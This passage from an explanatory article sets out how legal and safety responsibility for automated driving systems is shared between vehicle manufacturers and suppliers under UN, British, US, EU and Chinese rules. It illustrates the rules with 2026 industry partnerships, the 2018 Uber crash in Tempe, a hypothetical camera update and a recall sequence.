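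This approach makes the suppliers' evidence more important. In a safety case for the motorway function, the manufacturer has to explain why the camera's miss rate is acceptable, and much of the evidence can come only from the camera supplier. If approval depended on a track test instead, the manufacturer could pass it without knowing much about the camera.

### Who applies, and who shows the evidence

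Regulation No. 185 concerns the approval of motor vehicles "with regard to their Automated Driving Systems", so the approval covers a type of vehicle, and a driving system sold on its own cannot yet be approved under it. Japan's transport ministry says in an outline of the rules that the manufacturer presents the vehicle's safety and its own organisation to the authority before sale. EU approval law defines the manufacturer as whoever is responsible to the authority for the approval, even if they did not design or build every part. A manufacturer that bought the whole motorway function from one supplier would still be the applicant.

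Paragraph 5.1.4.2 of the global version requires the manufacturer to manage the safety requirements for the driving system throughout the supply chain. (Section 5 of the global version corresponds to section 7 of Regulation No. 185.) The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group that represents manufacturers and suppliers, supported the principle in its comments on the draft but objected to the paperwork. It pointed out that manufacturers often see little of the companies below their direct suppliers, that some suppliers are outside the regulator's jurisdiction, and that contracts and intellectual property may prevent disclosure.

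These obstacles are real, but they are a weak reason to ask for less, because a manufacturer that cannot find out who makes the camera's image chip also cannot find out whether the radar contains the same one. The group also makes a better argument, that requirements should be proportionate. The maker of the image chip should have to document more than the maker of the camera's housing.

UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping, gives a more concrete idea of what authorities may expect. It requires manufacturers to have suitable arrangements with suppliers, such as contracts and clear interfaces, so that the suppliers' own safety management meets most of the same requirements as the manufacturer's. A good DIA would be obvious evidence of this. For the new rules, GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a proposed explanation under which safety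 assurance covers the organisation "and also other involved parties".

Regulation No. 157 also divides the manufacturer's documents into two parts. The manufacturer gives the authority a formal package and keeps the confidential analyses, which it must open to inspectors. This is much like the joint reviews between manufacturer and supplier. However, the manufacturer in the example has only a summary of the camera's failure-rate calculation, so inspectors who want the full version need access from the camera supplier. The supplier doesn't have to grant it unless a contract or national law requires it to. The manufacturer should therefore settle the authority's access when it negotiates the DIA, since a supplier that refuses later could delay the approval of the whole car.

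The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also worries about leaks of supply chain documents, which reveal which suppliers a manufacturer chose and how it allocated safety requirements among them. The group wants everyone with access to sign a confidentiality agreement, and it wants assessors to judge each system against the regulation without being influenced by what they have seen at a competitor. The second request will be hard to enforce, because an assessor who has seen one camera supplier solve a problem with glare will naturally ask the next one about it, which may even improve the assessment.

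### Approving the driving system separately

In an October 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain and its approval agency, the VCA, suggest another option, which is to approve a driving system as a "separate technical unit". Authorities already approve parts such as lamps and tyres separately, which divides responsibility between the supplier and the vehicle manufacturer.

Suppose one company sells the same motorway function to three manufacturers. Today, each manufacturer would have to explain a system it didn't build when applying for approval. With a separate approval, the supplier could explain the system once, directly to the authority, without revealing its design to the manufacturers. The paper lists independent audits and fewer repeated assessments among the benefits.

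The paper also notes that the requirements are hard to split, that companies might withhold information, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A test rig can measure a tyre's grip, but a driving system's stopping distance depends on the vehicle's brakes, and its view of the road depends on where the sensors sit. The paper therefore proposes that the manufacturer and supplier share some of the safety management requirements and that validation take place in the vehicles. The result would resemble a safety element out of context with official approval, and the manufacturer would still have to check the supplier's assumptions against its own car. These are initial considerations, and the 2026 text does not depend on them.

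### The responsible company in Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised vehicle to have an *authorised self-driving entity*, which is generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. It need not be the company that built the car; the law commissions that designed the scheme expected that it could be a vehicle manufacturer or a software developer. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

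In the example, the manufacturer writes the driving software and would be the natural candidate. If a software company had written it, that company might be better placed because it could correct the software. However, it would then be responsible for a car whose brakes it could not change, so it would need a contract giving it data from the brake supplier and advance notice of any modification. The Act also makes it an offence to give false safety information or to withhold safety information in certain circumstances, so the entity has good reason to find out what its suppliers know.

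In the United States, the vehicle manufacturer certifies that the car meets the federal standards, and no authority approves it in advance. The manufacturer "bears full responsibility for compliance", as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation puts it. Recall law similarly treats a defect in original equipment (any part that was in the car when its first buyer received it) as a defect in the vehicle. If an original camera is defective, the vehicle manufacturer has to recall the cars and cannot refer the owners to the camera supplier.

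The supplier has duties too. If cars from several manufacturers contain the same defective part, the supplier has to report the defect in the part, and each vehicle manufacturer has to report it for its own cars. In May 2015, for example, Takata declared millions of its airbag inflators defective, and the vehicle manufacturers recalled the cars that contained them. NHTSA's guidance since 2016 has been that software counts as motor vehicle equipment, so a company that supplies only software can have the same reporting duty as Takata.

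China's car recall rules put the main duty on the vehicle's producer, but they also require parts makers to report possible defects to the regulator and inform the producer. The regulator can therefore learn of a problem before the producer has decided how to respond. On automated driving, China told the UN working party in January 2026 that its national regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

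Compensation for injured people follows separate rules. In Britain, the car's insurer pays first and can then claim against whoever was at fault. In the EU, a new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, and an injured person can generally claim the full amount from the vehicle manufacturer or from the maker of a defective component. The companies then divide the cost between themselves, and the DIA and the record of who promised what are useful evidence for doing so.

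### Three partnerships from 2026

Companies announced three arrangements in 2026 that divide the work differently. Valeo is Nissan's system supplier, Wayve's software goes into Mercedes-Benz cars, and Waymo puts its driving system on a Toyota vehicle. The table applies the rules above to each arrangement, assuming the system performs the whole driving task.

| Arrangement | Applicant under Regulation No. 185 | Responsible entity in Britain | Recall in the United States |
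|---|---|---|---|
| Valeo and Nissan | Nissan | Probably Nissan | Nissan, and Valeo too if other makes have the same defective part |
| Wayve and Mercedes-Benz | Mercedes-Benz | Either company | Mercedes-Benz, and Wayve too if other makes have the same defective software |
| Waymo and Toyota | Whoever presents the finished vehicle for approval | Probably Waymo, if it runs the service | Probably Waymo for the driving system and Toyota for the base vehicle |

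If the driver has to keep watching the road, the system is driver assistance, and the driver remains responsible for the driving. Neither Regulation No. 185 nor the British scheme applies to such a system, but American recall law would, because it covers every part of the car.

Valeo has the most familiar position, that of an ordinary Tier 1 supplier. Wayve's position is harder for its customer, because a manufacturer that buys a learned driving model has to defend it to the authority even though Wayve knows far more about how it was trained. Mercedes-Benz therefore needs either deep access to Wayve's evidence or a great deal of trust in Wayve.

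In May 2024, one of Waymo's driverless cars, a Jaguar, hit a utility pole in Phoenix. Waymo filed a recall for the driving system in 672 cars and corrected the software itself. NHTSA registered this as an equipment recall, and Jaguar did not have to recall its cars. Responsibility was easy to assign because Waymo owned and operated the fleet. It would be harder to assign if Toyota installed the system in its factory and sold the cars to private buyers, because the system would then be original equipment and Toyota would also be responsible for the recall.

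The companies' roles in these partnerships are public, but their supply contracts usually aren't. These contracts settle who pays for a recall, who may read the cars' logs and who can stop an update. Some of the legal responsibility will become public later, through the register of authorised vehicles that Britain will publish and through American recall reports, which identify the company that filed them.

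### Tempe, March 2018

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the best-documented case of a safety function that did not carry over from one company's system to another's. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. An Uber employee was at the wheel to supervise the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019.

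| Time before impact | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | Reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognised that a collision was imminent and held back its braking for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alert and began to slow down |
| 0 seconds | Hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

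Each time Uber's software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily. The safety driver was supposed to act during that second, but she had been looking at her phone.

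The Volvo had its own collision-warning and automatic braking system, which could recognise pedestrians. It was available when a person drove, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber told the investigators it did this because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and because the Volvo's brake module had no rule for prioritising braking commands if both systems sent them.

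Both reasons arose from Uber combining the two systems, not from a defect in either company's product. Volvo did not need a priority rule in a car with one automatic braking system, and Uber's radar worked on its own. Uber solved the problem by removing a safety function, Volvo's automatic braking. In the terms of ISO 26262, the combined car was a new item, and someone needed to analyse how losing that function affected the car's risk. Uber in effect gave the braking task to the person at the wheel, then did too little to make sure that this person was watching.

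Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from this result, and a simulation cannot reproduce every detail of that night. Still, even a much less favourable result would mean that the system would have had a good chance of saving her life if it had been on.

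The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, not the deactivation of Volvo's braking. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and arranged for Volvo's braking to stay on while its own system drove. The incompatibility could therefore be solved, and it is hard to see why a priority rule for the brakes was not in place before the fatal crash.

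The manufacturer in the example faces the same choice, because its car has both ordinary emergency braking and the motorway function. If both can command the brakes, the brake supplier needs a requirement such as "apply the stronger of two valid braking commands". The supplier may not know that two systems can command the brakes, so it will not write this requirement unasked. The rule could also cause unnecessary braking if one system mistakes a poster for an obstacle, so the manufacturer has to analyse it at vehicle level before giving it to the supplier.

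Draft guidance on the new UN rules that GlobalAutoRegs summarises would require a manufacturer to find the root cause of any collision involving its driving system during real-world testing. If the system played a part, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it has dealt with the causes. This would prevent a company from treating a crash like Uber's in Arizona as purely the operator's mistake when it later applies for approval, though it would not have helped in Arizona itself, where Uber was only testing.

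### A software update by one supplier

The division of responsibility has to keep working when vehicles are changed after sale. Suppose the camera in the example sometimes mistakes people pictured on the backs of lorries for pedestrians, which makes customers' cars brake unnecessarily. The camera supplier corrects this with an update that makes the camera wait for two more frames before it reports a new object. At 20 frames per second, this adds 100 ms, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 3.6 metres.

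In the camera supplier's tests, the updated camera makes fewer false reports, misses no more vehicles than before and still reports faults in time. But when the radar reports a stationary object, the manufacturer's driving software still waits 150 ms for the camera to confirm it. If the camera doesn't confirm it by then, the software ignores the object for the next second. The update has increased the time the camera takes to confirm a stationary car from 80 ms to 180 ms, so the software now ignores the car for a second, during which the vehicle travels 36 metres.

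A proper *impact analysis*, which examines what a change affects, would go to all the companies.

| Company | What it should check | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Camera supplier | Misses, false reports and delay for each type of object | Objects appear 100 ms later |
| Manufacturer | Every rule that depends on the camera's timing | The software has to wait 250 ms instead of 150 |
| Radar supplier | Whether the radar can track a stationary car reliably during the longer wait | Confirmation or a new test |
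| Computer supplier | Whether the computer can store and compare the additional reports | No change |
| Brake supplier | Whether the brakes can make up for some of the lost time | An offer with a price |

The manufacturer then has to install both changes together, because a car with the new camera software and the old driving software would be more dangerous than one with neither change. It should also check ordinary emergency braking, which uses the same camera. For these reasons, no supplier should be allowed to send an update directly to customers' cars, even if it has the technical means.

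UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, already requires manufacturers to have a process for identifying how an updated system depends on other systems and whether the update affects the vehicle's approval. How large a change to an automated driving system can be before the approval authority must reassess it has not been settled. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the drafting group's topics for future work includes "system updates and thresholds".

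In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" under which authorities would check how a company trains, tests and changes its models, so they would not have to approve each updated model again. Weekly updates would hardly be possible if each one needed approval. But the camera supplier in the example could have an excellent process and still cause the problem with stationary cars. An audit would therefore have to cover the exchange between the companies, and preferably follow a few real updates from one company to the next.

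### From a broken camera to a recall

Faults that appear in customers' cars travel in the other direction, from the workshop or the road back to the company that made the part. The path for a hardware fault in the United States might look like this, with invented details:

1. During a cold January, workshops in Minnesota replace 14 cameras and send them to the camera supplier. It finds cracked solder joints in nine of them, all on image chips from a factory that the chip maker began using the year before.
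2. The camera supplier informs the manufacturer and lists the serial numbers. The DIA's provisions for production and service should set a deadline for this.
3. The manufacturer matches the serial numbers to 38,000 cars. It also works out what a cracked joint does on the road. Most of the cameras report the fault, but a few briefly send an old picture with a new counter value, which the software accepts.
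4. The manufacturer concludes that this is a safety defect. It has five working days to report it to NHTSA, and its report has to identify the supplier of the part.
5. The manufacturer notifies the owners within 60 days. It disables the motorway function in severe frost through a software update and replaces the cameras free of charge as new ones arrive.
6. The camera supplier checks its other customers. If two more makes contain the same cameras, it has to file its own report, and those manufacturers have to examine their cars.

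The longest delay is probably between the second and fourth steps. The camera supplier may hesitate to call the cracks a defect, because this could decide who pays for 38,000 cameras. The manufacturer may want proof before it announces a recall. The five days begin only when the manufacturer determines that there is a safety defect, although NHTSA also holds manufacturers to the date when they should have done so. A DIA can help by requiring the supplier to report suspicions early and stating that an early report is not an admission of fault.

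The new UN rules add the cars themselves as a second source of information. In the draft global text, the thresholds for reporting a crash included injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires towing. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers these too broad, since an injured person might need only a bandage and a modern car may need towing because of a broken sensor. But a manufacturer that relies on crashes to find faulty cameras will find them rather late.

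Near misses would give an earlier warning. In October, the European Commission told the drafting group about a test of possible indicators on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, meaning it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random normal drive about 88 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The indicator can help reveal that something is wrong with a fleet, but not whether the cause is the camera, the radar or the driving software.

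To find that out, the manufacturer needs a record of what each part reported in the seconds before the event. Recording everything would be expensive, and CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive data retention requirements would needlessly raise storage costs. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the messages that cross a company boundary, such as the camera's list of objects and the braking command, for a short time before each near miss. These messages are small compared with video and reveal little about any company's design.

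With an end-to-end model, such messages largely disappear. When Japan presented an approach to these systems to the drafting group in October, its concerns included the difficulty of reproducing a system's behaviour and of finding root causes after an accident. If nobody can tell whether the camera, the training data or the model caused a car to miss a lorry, the manufacturer may have to disable the function in every car that has it, and its suppliers may have no agreed basis for sharing the cost.
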